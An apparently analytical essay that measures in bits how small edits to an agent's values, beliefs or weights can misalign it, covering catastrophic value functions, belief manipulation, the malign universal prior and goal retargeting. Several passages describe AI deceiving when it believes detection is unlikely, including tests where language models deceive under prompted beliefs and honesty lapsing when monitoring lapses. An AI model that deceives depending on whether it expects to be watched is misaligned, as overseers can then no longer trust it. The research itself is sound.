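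A value function g is η-catastrophic if strong enough optimization of g brings the average of f to η or below, whatever the optimizer and starting probabilities. It is catastrophic if η is the lowest value f takes, which means people end up in the worst possible state.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. The researchers can guarantee only that f and g disagree on at most a share β of the states. Suppose people do not score every state the same and give no state a 1. Theorem 4.1 shows that some catastrophic g then passes this test if and only if β is at least 1/|X|. The proof copies f and changes the worst state's score to 1. That state is now the agent's unique favourite, so a strong enough optimizer will bring it about. If β is below 1/|X|, even one disagreement is too many, so only f itself can pass.

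The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each train. Each train can go straight (a) or turn (b). Turning slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight (aa) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns (ab) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns (ba) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash (bb) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

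The agent is right about three settings out of four, including which of those three is best, and it will still crash the trains.

With n switches there are 2^n settings, and naming one of them takes n bits. A table that gives each setting of 20 switches an 8-bit score takes about 8.4 million bits. An instruction to give one setting the top score takes only 20 bits plus a few operations. To rule out every such error, the researchers would need to get the disagreement below one setting in a million. Going from 20 to 100 switches adds 80 bits to the instruction and expands the table to about 10^30 entries.

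The full table overstates how complex the human values are in this case, because a short rule such as "avoid crashes, then avoid turns" could probably generate every score. The instruction might then be about as long as the description of the values, but it would still be short. It could also avoid naming the setting, since "find the lowest score and make it the highest" takes a few operations for any number of switches.

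Theorem 4.2 gives slightly more reason for hope. If people give at least three different scores and consider s of the states perfect, a catastrophic g can pass the test only if β is at least (s + 1)/|X|. The agent has to mark down every perfect state and promote the worst one, because otherwise an optimizer could settle on a perfect state. If half the states are perfect, the agent has to be wrong about more than half of them.

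This protection does not hold when the change is measured in bits. However many perfect states there are, the instruction "Change every 1 to 0, then give this state a 1" is only a few operations longer than an instruction that changes a single state. Perfect states therefore protect against an agent with a few scattered errors, but not against one changed by a short edit.

Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, where a state is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1. Here the researchers test on sampled states, and can guarantee that the probability of f and g differing by more than α is below β. For any positive α and β, however small, a catastrophic g still passes. The proof constructs g by adding a spike to f at a point where f is lowest, so that g reaches 1 there. The spike is thin enough that the test nearly always misses it.

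A stricter test makes this error slightly longer to describe. If the test samples states evenly, a spike that it hits less than once in a billion samples takes about 30 bits to locate, and halving β adds about one bit. But "the point where f is lowest" is again a shorter description of the spike's location, if the agent can find that point.

A change that takes many bits to specify can also be harmless. Suppose the human scores in the 20-switch railway were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. An editor could replace the lower half with new random scores between 0 and 0.45, which would take more than 3 million bits to specify. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring setting would behave exactly as before.

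### Missing attributes and wrong weights

Errors in real objectives are more likely to be omissions than single wrong scores. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model such omissions using a world with a set of attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

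One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of four scores: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these scores can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no score can go below zero. The sum is then 16. As the system shifts resources equally to revenue and engagement, the sum rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Someone who checked the results early on would have thought the objective was working well.

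If an agent gives each of 1,000 attributes a weight, removing one takes 10 bits to identify the attribute and a few operations to set its weight to zero. The fragility thesis includes an example of losing a single value this way, a future that has everything people value except novelty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the losses can be arbitrarily large under a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any given level of value, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The result also requires an unmentioned attribute that can fall low enough.

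The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that things get worse. In an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute can go below zero. An agent that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If both attributes started at 3, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although leaving attributes out can clearly do harm with such a function too.

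Neth proposes a condition called actual balance. It requires that some attribute the objective leaves out is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, maximising the incomplete objective must eventually leave people worse off than they started. It holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3, and fails when they start at 2. This seems a better way to judge an omission, because it depends on how much the missing attribute contributes to the world as it is, which is unrelated to how many bits it takes to leave the attribute out.

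An agent can also care about all the right attributes and still weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic value function of this kind exists if and only if people value some efficient state at η or less. A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction is efficient, because raising satisfaction would mean serving fewer meals. Some agent that values both will therefore choose it.

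Wrong weights often do limited damage, though. Suppose people value 2a + b, the agent values a + 2b, and a² + b² can be at most 100. Swapping the two weights takes very little information, and it leaves people with 20% less than the best possible total (17.9 instead of 22.4). If the agent gives b a hundred times the weight of a, people still get about 10. Such an agent can reach the worst state by human standards only if that state is also efficient, which Cross and colleagues call possible but "not terribly natural".

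### How hard the agent optimizes

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic value functions can pass a test, but their theorems don't show how often training would produce one. They point out that the spike in their continuous example is an unnatural function, and that most natural functions that pass a strict test would probably be well aligned. A network that had learned that turns are bad would have to make a special exception to like the setting where both trains turn. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider a prior that favours simple functions, but its probabilities depend heavily on the choice of reference machine.

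The results also describe what happens as optimization becomes unlimited, and weaker optimization can lead to the opposite conclusion. The 20-switch railway shows this when human scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, every setting is equally likely at the start, and the agent wrongly gives the worst setting a 1. A Boltzmann optimizer gives roughly the following results.

| Power (k) | Chance of the worst setting | Average human value |
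|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 200 | 99.999% | 0.00001 |

The error is the same in every row. The agent is very useful up to a power of 50, because the one setting it is wrong about competes with about a million that it is right about. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits a designer can communicate, some reward function within that limit, optimized at some strength, makes the agent do better than it would with no information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

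Neth suggests letting an AI pursue an objective until people notice things getting worse, then switching it off. It may be hard to tell when to do that. In the railway example, the average improves for a long time before it collapses, and the first clear sign of trouble could be a crash. The approach also assumes that the AI will let people switch it off.

Taylor proposed another option in 2016, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share q of actions instead of always taking the best one. If the railway agent picks from the top 1% of settings, it chooses among about 10,500, so its chance of picking the worst setting is about one in 10,500. The average human value is about 0.895, compared with 0.9 for a perfect agent.

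But a quantilizer is safe only if bad actions are rare among those it scores highly. Reversing every score is an even shorter edit than naming one setting, and it makes the top 1% the worst 1% by human standards, with an average value of about 0.005. Other ways of weakening optimization have the same problem. The penalty that kept GPT-2 close to its original model, for example, did not stop it from learning the reversed reward.

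## Changing beliefs instead of values

Someone who wants an agent's help can change its beliefs instead of its values, so that helping them looks like the best way for the agent to achieve its own aims. A miser who believes a fund will double his savings hands them over without becoming any more generous.

When an editor changes beliefs instead of values, the target set contains agents that keep their utility function but now believe that serving the chosen beneficiary has the highest expected utility. The instruction can be as short as one that changes values. To make the toy agent with 1,000 outcomes serve agent number 612, an editor could write "set the odds of the following claim", an 8-bit number for the odds, "doing what this agent wants brings about my highest-scoring outcome", the 10-bit number 612 and "stop". This instruction takes 42 bits, the same as one that copies 612's scores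 into the value table.

The two edited agents would act alike at first. But the one with the false belief serves 612 only as a means to what it wants, so it will stop if it finds a better means or discovers that the belief is false.

### The upkeep of a false belief

Most manipulators cannot edit an agent's beliefs directly, so they have to supply evidence that seems to support their claim. The strength of that evidence can also be measured in bits. An observation that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false provides one bit of evidence and doubles the claim's odds.

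Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 2^20, about one in a million, that serving 612 achieves its own aims. The manipulator needs 20 bits of apparent evidence to bring the odds to even, and 10 more to bring them to about 1,000 to 1. But if the claim is false, the agent will keep making observations that fit the truth better. An observation that favours the truth by 4 to 1 removes 2 bits, so ten of them take an agent with even odds back to where it began. To keep the odds at even through n such observations, the manipulator has to supply a total of

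20 + 2n

bits. After about 4,000 observations, this matches the 8,024 bits needed to install an arbitrary value table.

However, supplying many bits of evidence may take few bits of instruction. A program that forges new support after every contrary observation might be a few lines long. Maintaining the false belief is hard because the manipulator needs lasting control over what the agent observes, and the agent has to find the forgeries convincing. If the agent thinks a liar would send a certain message one time in 1,000 when the claim is false, the message can provide at most about 10 bits of evidence for the claim. Repeating it adds little if the same liar could have sent every copy.

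A changed terminal value, something the agent wants for its own sake, needs no such upkeep. If an editor gives outcome 7 the top score, the agent can learn how likely outcome 7 is, how to bring it about and how much people hate it. None of this is evidence against the score, because the score doesn't predict anything. Evidence does matter if the new value refers to something the agent has to find out, such as 612's wishes. The agent can then correct its beliefs about those wishes, but it will still aim to fulfil them.

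### Beliefs that evidence does not reach

Some false beliefs need no upkeep either. If the claim and the truth lead the agent to expect the same observations, each observation provides zero bits, and the original 20 bits keep the odds even forever. For example, an agent promised a reward after its permanent shutdown will never see whether the reward comes. Other false beliefs are tested occasionally. If one observation in 1,000 bears on the claim and removes 2 bits, the upkeep averages 0.002 bits per observation.

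A manipulator can protect a false belief by adding an explanation for the evidence against it. Suppose a contrary observation has a probability of 80% if the claim is false and 20% if it is true, which gives the ratio of 4 to 1. The manipulator now adds that enemies fake contrary observations 80% of the time. The observation is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it no longer weakens the belief. If the agent starts by giving the enemies odds of about one in 1,000, the longer story takes 10 more bits of evidence to install. It saves 2 bits per contrary observation, so after five of them it needs less evidence in total than the simpler lie.

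Other beliefs last because they stop the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct them. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model a chatbot that can either agree with users or correct their mistakes. The chatbot wrongly assumes that the approval rates for the two kinds of answer add up to 100%. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 90% of honest ones. A chatbot that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. One that starts out honest sees 90% approval, infers that agreeing would get 10%, and stays honest. Each habit produces data that seem to justify it, a situation economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

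### Honesty that depends on a belief about detection

Xu and colleagues use the same approach to model deception. An agent can act honestly for a certain payoff V_H. It can also deceive, for a payoff of V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone detects it, where V_S is the highest of the three payoffs and V_F the lowest. Deceiving looks worthwhile if the agent believes the chance of detection is below

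p* = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

With payoffs of 100 for success, 10 for honesty and −100 for detection, p* is 45%. The model assumes that the true chance of detection is above p*, so honesty is the better choice. It also assumes that the agent's estimate of this chance can move only within a fixed range, whatever the agent observes. The long-run outcome depends on where this range lies.

| Agent | Range of possible estimates | Long-run conduct |
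|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Entirely below p* | Always deceives |
| Conflicted | Partly below p* and partly above | Can stay honest, but deception can recur |
| Pessimistic | Entirely above p* | Always honest |

Each detection raises the overconfident agent's estimate towards the top of its range, but even the top is too low to deter the agent. The pessimistic agent stays honest even if the true chance of detection is zero.

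The conflicted agent is the one that a little evidence could change. If it puts the chance of being caught at 50%, it expects a payoff of 0 from deceiving, so it stays honest and never finds out how often deception succeeds. If it puts the chance at 40%, it expects 20 and tries deception. Because the true chance is above p*, it then learns from experience to stop. But if monitoring lapsed and the true chance fell below p*, it would learn to continue. Its honesty doesn't depend on continued monitoring as long as it never tries deception, but trying it once during a lapse could end that honesty.

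Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build pessimism into an agent's range of possible beliefs. This would protect the agent from misleading evidence, but not from an editor, who would need only a few bits to change the range from 90–100% to 0–10%.

In a test of the model, six language models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 Nano, played a game with the payoffs above. Each run lasted 50 rounds, of which the language model could see the latest 10, and a prompt set its beliefs about the chance of detection. With the overconfident prompt, which simulated a range of 0–10%, the language models deceived nearly 100% of the time even as the true chance approached certainty. With the pessimistic prompt, they almost never deceived, even when the true chance was zero. With the conflicted prompt, they deceived less as the true chance rose, but deception often continued above 45%.

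Ten detections in a row are ten billion times more likely if the chance of detection is 100% than if it is 10%, so they provide about 33 bits of evidence. A model that ignores this much evidence may be treating the prompt as an order rather than a belief it can revise. The tests therefore tell us little about how firmly a model would hold a belief it formed in training.

### The universal prior and its manipulators

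Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that a predictor could fall under the influence of manipulators in another universe who never make contact with it. Mark Xu set out the argument step by step in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The predictor in the argument uses the universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions. It considers every program that would have printed its observations so far, and bases its forecast on what these programs print next. A program 10 bits shorter than another has about 1,000 times the weight.

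Suppose the observations come from a camera. The true hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. A rival program simulates a different universe, simple enough to describe in very few bits, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings predict what the camera will record and write their predictions in the part of their universe that the program prints. The predictions are correct until an important decision depends on one, and then the beings write whatever will lead to the decision they want.

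Mark Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to lying need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the switch into it. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the beings who evolve there come up with the plan to start lying.

### A simple universe with agents in it

Mark Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The shortest program he cites for it takes 6 bytes. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 square of cells, which takes 8 bytes, and that 2 more bytes would specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

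The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. The evidence offered for it is a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and one of 12 cells that copies itself in a related game, and both are far from intelligent life. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, adds that life would probably have to evolve fairly quickly, because specifying a very late moment in the universe's history may take many bits. One answer is that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so the beings could wait for a moment that is easy to describe and begin writing then.

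### Why the beings would bother

The beings might notice that their physics is very simple and conclude that their universe has a large weight in predictions made elsewhere. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to influence those predictions. They do not all have to agree on this. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a discussion of his original post, Christiano considers a civilisation that makes the attempt with a probability of only 1%. This penalises the hypothesis by about 7 bits, because 2^7 is roughly 100.

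The attempt would take computing power that the beings could use for things they value in their own universe. Mark Xu replies that most of the computation needed is the same however many universes they try to influence, and they could influence a large number. Wyeth suspects that caring about other universes in this way is a philosophical mistake, in which case advanced civilisations might not do it.

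Competition is another difficulty, because if many civilisations with different values try to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, and if they foresee this they may not try. Mark Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Alternatively, if 100 universes had equal weight, each could try with a probability of 1%, so that they shared the influence without wasting effort. This would be hard to arrange, since civilisations that cannot communicate would have to predict each other well enough to settle on the same plan.

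### Limits on computation

Like K, the universal prior is uncomputable. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that beings inside a program therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can only study predictors that use some computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything is extremely slow, so the beings could not influence a predictor that used one. They could still influence the universal prior, but they could not foresee the results.

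The beings also face a timing problem. The predictor runs many programs, including the one that contains them. If they simulate the predictor in full, they have to simulate themselves inside it, along with a great deal that is irrelevant. The simulation always lags behind, so by the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment is already in their past.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's post replied that influencing a choice doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without simulating the government and the other nine experts. Another commenter pointed out that a program can approximate the universal prior, although, as with K, nobody can tell how close the approximation is.

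nostalgebraist answered that small errors can matter a great deal when a system contains a model of itself. The comparison was with air flowing over a wing, where a theory that ignores the very thin layer of slow air at the surface gets the whole flow wrong. The example of the experts does seem to show that rough influence is possible. Writing exactly the right false bits at the right moment is a much harder task, and none of the replies explain how the beings would do it.

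Designers could also penalise slow programs directly. The speed prior adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time, so a program that runs for 2^100 steps counts as 100 bits longer. This would make the rival much less probable if its beings needed that long to evolve and study other universes. But a universe that produced intelligent life quickly might still be fairly probable.

### Finding the output

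The beings also have to write in the right place, but they cannot see which events in their universe the program prints. In the discussion of Christiano's post, his critic describes a program with 80 output instructions, each of which may print 0, print 1 or do nothing. The beings may understand their physics perfectly and still know nothing about these instructions, because printing affects nothing they can observe. There are 3^80 possibilities, so guessing correctly takes about 127 bits, however intelligent the beings are.

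Christiano accepts that the beings cannot find out which output rule applies, but argues that the true hypothesis has the same problem. Very few output rules print the recordings of one particular camera. In a universe like the Game of Life, such a rule would have to decode the magnetisation of part of a hard drive as it moved across the grid. The beings, by contrast, can write to many places at once and choose those that simple rules are most likely to read, such as the most energetic events in their universe or patterns the size of stars. He compares this to building a beacon, whereas the camera's makers did not have output rules in mind.

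This is a good reply, because the argument only requires the rival to be short relative to the truth. Christiano concedes that the camera has some advantages, since it exists earlier in history and in a universe with fewer other interesting things for a rule to pick out. He considers these advantages small.

### Comparing the rival with the truth

Both programs have to specify our universe, since the beings have to pick it out from all the others they might simulate. If this takes the same number of bits in each case, it drops out of the comparison. Let T be the number of further bits the true hypothesis needs to pick out the camera's data within our universe. The rival needs U bits for the beings' universe, C for the place where the program reads its output, M for the chance that the beings make the attempt, and T′ to pick out this predictor from all those they want to influence. It has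 at least as much weight as the truth if

U + C + M + T′ ≤ T.

T′ can be smaller than T because the beings are interested only in predictions that matter. The true hypothesis can't narrow the possibilities this way. Under the universal prior, the observations could have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so its program needs bits to specify an instrument on an inhabited planet. Mark Xu guesses that the beings could consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and only one in 1,000 of the decisions made there, which together would reduce T′ by 30 to 40 bits.

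His estimate of 128 bits covers U and C, and Christiano's example gives an M of 7. The rival therefore needs to save 135 bits, about 100 more than these guesses provide. The missing 100 might come from the awkwardness of reading a camera, but nobody has worked out how many bits that takes. Mark Xu also suggests that the predictor's observations would contain at least a million bytes of information, far more than the 1,000 bytes for a universe. But the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference in their lengths, so a rival 1,000 bytes longer than the truth would have its weight reduced by a factor of 2^8,000.

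Whether the rival gets ahead may depend on the reference machine. That dependence is why a difference of 100 bits between two descriptions usually means little, but a predictor has to use a particular machine, and then the difference matters. The beings can focus on predictors whose machines give their universe a short description, and the guess of one in a million to one in a billion is based on this. A possible defence is to use very precise historical data to choose the predictor's machine, since the beings would have to simulate that history to know whether the predictor was worth targeting.

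Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, compares the hypotheses differently. Suppose the beings' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in how it began, and the beings run a trillion simulations of our world. If each simulation takes about as many bits to pick out as the real world, together they have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. This assumes that civilisations like ours fairly often run such simulations.

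These hypotheses can also lose weight over time, as a false belief does when nothing maintains it. A hypothesis that gives a 50% chance of interference at each important moment loses one bit each time such a moment passes without interference. One that gives a 1% chance loses a bit about every 69 moments. Wyeth concludes that a predictor should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation, though perhaps only after many years. Wei Dai answers that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from up-to-date copies of the real world, so that the hypotheses' combined weight would not fall.

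In a review of Mark Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy traces the problem to what she calls cartesianism, in which hypotheses refer directly to the agent's own observations. Such an agent treats its position in the world as a surprising fact to explain, and the hypothesis that simulators are targeting it explains that fact well. Kosoy thinks this threatens any sufficiently powerful cartesian AI that favours simple explanations, whether or not it uses the universal prior. An agent that took for granted that it is a physical part of the world would avoid the problem. Wyeth agrees that the universal prior lacks this assumption, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

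### Whether the predictor should discount such hypotheses

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the case without the universal prior. People ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with neighbouring aliens or of giving in to the aliens' unjust demands. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better. But the oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle at such a moment take few resources to run, so there may be millions for every real one. It also reasons that most simulators probably have values closer to the aliens', and would reward an oracle that advised surrender by showing it a satisfied president. It therefore predicts approval for surrender, and the people in the real world give in.

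Matolcsi argues that the people's main mistake was to ask for the probability of a good result, ignoring that a decision matters far more in the real world than in a short simulation. If a simulation is 1,000 times likelier but the real decision affects a billion times as much, the real case should count a million times more. That is an advantage of about 20 bits, the 30 from importance minus the 10 from probability.

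This seems like a good answer for an agent that weighs its actions by their total effects, since it can believe it is probably in a simulation and still act as if it were not. But it doesn't protect people who take their probabilities from a predictor and make the decision themselves.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could refuse to let simulators influence it, so they would have no reason to simulate it. Another objected that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can work out what refusing would achieve, and those beliefs come from the same prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like any other belief about what will happen.

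Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post thought the problem was irrelevant to real AI. They argued that an AI developed from a language model would probably not use such a naive procedure to work out where it is, and could dismiss malign universes as people do. Someone replied in defence of the argument that it was an extreme case of a common problem, in which a badly chosen prior leads to unexpected behaviour.

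## Whether trained agents have a goal that can be replaced

An editor can redirect the toy agent in a few operations because its designers gave it a value table and a planner that works with any table. Nobody decides where a trained network stores its values. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and whatever goal it ends up with may be spread across all those numbers.

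### What makes a goal separable

Suppose an agent consists of a part g and a remainder F. Its goal is separable if replacing g with any g′ from a wide range of alternatives produces an agent that pursues the new goal about as well as one made for that goal. The change is then at most as long as a description of g′ plus some fixed code, as with the toy agent's table.

Engineers sometimes deliberately build agents whose goals can be replaced. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes goal-conditioned control, in which a robot's controller takes the desired outcome as an input, so engineers don't need a separate controller for every task. The input can be a picture of the finished scene, in which case engineers can change the robot's goal by supplying a new picture.

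A table of responses has no separate part that specifies a goal. Two programs could both play noughts and crosses perfectly and choose the same move in every position, so that nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. One works through the possible continuations and picks the best move, while the other looks up the position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, an editor can fix the first program by changing the line of code that recognises a win. The table has no such line, so the editor has to work out new moves and write them in.

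An agent's goal can also be spread over many habits. A forager might have 300 habits, such as "pick ripe berries when they are near" and "head for shelter at dusk", each with a strength that helps determine what the forager does when several apply. If each strength takes 8 bits, an editor could reset them all with 2,400 bits and make the forager care far more about berries. But no setting of the strengths would make it build a boat, because each habit combines a preference with a skill and none of them involves boats.

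### Using description length to detect a goal

One proposed test for a goal is to see how the shortest description of an agent's behaviour grows with its environment. If there are |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions, almost every table that assigns an action to each observation takes about

|O| × log₂|A|

bits to describe, even for someone who has complete data on the environment. A planner with a simple goal takes a fixed number of bits, whatever the size of the environment. In a maze of 100 squares with four possible moves, an arbitrary table takes 200 bits, and in a maze of a million squares it takes 2 million. "Take the shortest path to the exit" is equally long for both mazes, given a map.

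A short description is not enough to show that an agent has a goal, though. The policy "always go left" is short, but few people would say that an agent following it has a goal. The test's proposer agreed that it doesn't, because the agent does nothing to make sure it can still go left if something gets in its way.

A bigger limitation is that description length doesn't depend on how an agent works. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code train a chess network of a billion bytes, and 100 bytes of that code check for checkmate. If computing time is unlimited, "run the training, then play" is a complete description of the trained player, so the description is about 50,000 bytes long even if the network is a huge collection of habits. Replacing the 100 bytes gives a description of a player with a different aim. The length of the change is therefore at most about 50,000 bytes whether or not the goal is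 separable. If the goal is separable, there is also a short change that doesn't involve repeating the training.

The proposal also matters for stability, because an error in a short goal that generates a whole policy can spread to every action, whereas an error in one table entry spoils only one. The proposer suggested a compromise in which the agent has a short goal plus explicit rules for unusual situations that the goal would handle badly.

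A different test compares the complexity of a policy with that of the goal it serves. It has to count the goal's complexity because, as Mindermann and Armstrong found, one can always invent a goal that fits a policy perfectly. Under this test, a policy π has a goal-directedness of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by the standard of U and those beliefs. D is the number of bits by which the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. The cost C is description length plus a charge that, like the speed prior's, grows with the logarithm of the computing time, and also with that of the memory used.

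Suppose it takes 800 bits to specify U, 10,000 to specify the beliefs, and 1,000,000 to specify the simplest policy that does as well. Then g can be as high as 989,200. If U is the contrived goal of doing whatever the policy does, specifying it takes about as many bits as specifying the policy, so g is close to zero. A high g therefore requires a goal that is much easier to check than to achieve, like checkmate.

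It is unclear whether a policy with a high score can have only one goal. The proposer conjectured that any two goals that explain such a policy would recommend almost equally good actions, but later thought the first formal version of the conjecture was false.

A related test by Orseau and colleagues computes the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as a device. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau's team tried it only in small grid worlds.

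*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such test can be objective, because it shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. A mouse that heads for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This ambiguity also makes it hard to measure changes to a goal. An edit that makes the mouse seek olives replaces its goal if the goal was cheese, but not if the goal was to stop being hungry.

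### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022) proposes using a separable goal to make AI safe in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a trained AI has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to achieve any goal. Engineers would find both and connect the search process to the concept. This is the same short edit that could make the toy agent serve somebody else, with the engineers choosing whom the AI serves.

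Wentworth lists several difficulties with his plan. Engineers would probably have to express the target in the AI's own concepts, since it may have no single concept that fits. They might also have to repeat the edit during training, before an AI with the wrong target became capable. And the plan does not help them choose the right target, which is especially important if the AI is superintelligent.

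The main objection in the comments on Wentworth's post was that capable systems probably won't rely on search in this way. A network with limited computing power can compare ten plans, or perhaps a million, but nowhere near 10^100. Suppose that only one of 10^100 possible plans is good. Identifying it takes 332 bits, and choosing the best of a million candidates supplies at most 20 of them. The other 312 have to come from the process that generates the candidates, and an editor who replaces only the standard for comparing plans leaves that process generating plans for the old goal.

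Wentworth replied that an agent can generate good candidates for any goal by temporarily ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the destination, which is a useful guide wherever the destination is. Shortcuts like this depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so they would still work after the edit.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with many shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If an editor retargeted it to own as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those shortcuts would no longer help, and neither would its table of solved endgames. Stockfish would still search, but it would lose most of its skill, so its goal is not separable in the full sense. The reply was that such a specialised system wouldn't be the kind of general AI people worry about.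 This is reasonable, but generality comes in degrees. As the commenter pointed out, people can attempt almost anything but are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go.

They also disagreed about whether an editor could retarget a person. Wentworth thought so, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The example shows that people can apply the same abilities to new tasks, but the colleague presumably took on these tasks for reasons that stayed the same, so it is weaker evidence that an editor could replace those reasons. Wentworth answered a similar worry about AI by saying that engineers should retarget only the outermost search, which sets tasks for all the others.

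People may have no outermost search. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that human values are many separate influences on decisions, which they call shards, each active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The pleasure reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, making them more likely in similar situations. A person with such values would resemble the forager, and changing what they want would mean changing many shards.

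*Shard theory is it true for humans* raises the objection that the theory resembles conditioning and leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For instance, someone who decides on principle to stop eating meat changes their behaviour at home, in restaurants and at weddings at once, without separate reinforcement in each place. If people can do this, some changes to a collection of shards could take little information to specify.

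### A transplant of 500 weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study posted in June 2025, tested Wentworth's idea on a small agent, a network with about 5 million parameters and a memory of recent observations. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. It was trained by reinforcement learning over a billion steps of play, with rewards for a long list of achievements. The game seemed likely to encourage planning, since many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

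The study first used linear probes to look for the goal in the agent's activations, the numbers the network computes as it plays. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. The probes were trained to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were very accurate, but so were baseline probes given only the agent's observations. Adding the directions defined by the probes' weights to the agent's activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

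The study concluded that the agent does not represent explicit goals. The comparison with the baseline is rather weak evidence for this. If the screen and inventory already show what any sensible player would do next, a probe can't do much better than the baseline even if the agent represents a goal. The failure to redirect the agent is better evidence, but it applies only to goals stored in this simple linear form.

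Changing the weights worked much better. The study trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with one of 12 rewards, including killing cows, making torches, gathering coal and placing stone on lava. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The study then transplanted only the weights that had changed most in a retrained copy, the donor, into the original agent. Depending on the objective, 500 to 50,000 of the 5,000,000 weights were enough for the original agent to match the donor's average score over 1,000 games.

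Specifying a change to 500 of the network's 5,000,000 weights takes about 15,400 bits, or 2 kilobytes, compared with 10 megabytes for the whole network. There are about 2^7,400 ways to choose the 500 positions, so recording the choice takes about 7,400 bits, and the new values take another 8,000 at 16 bits each. For 50,000 weights, the positions take about 404,000 bits and the values 800,000, which comes to about 150 kilobytes.

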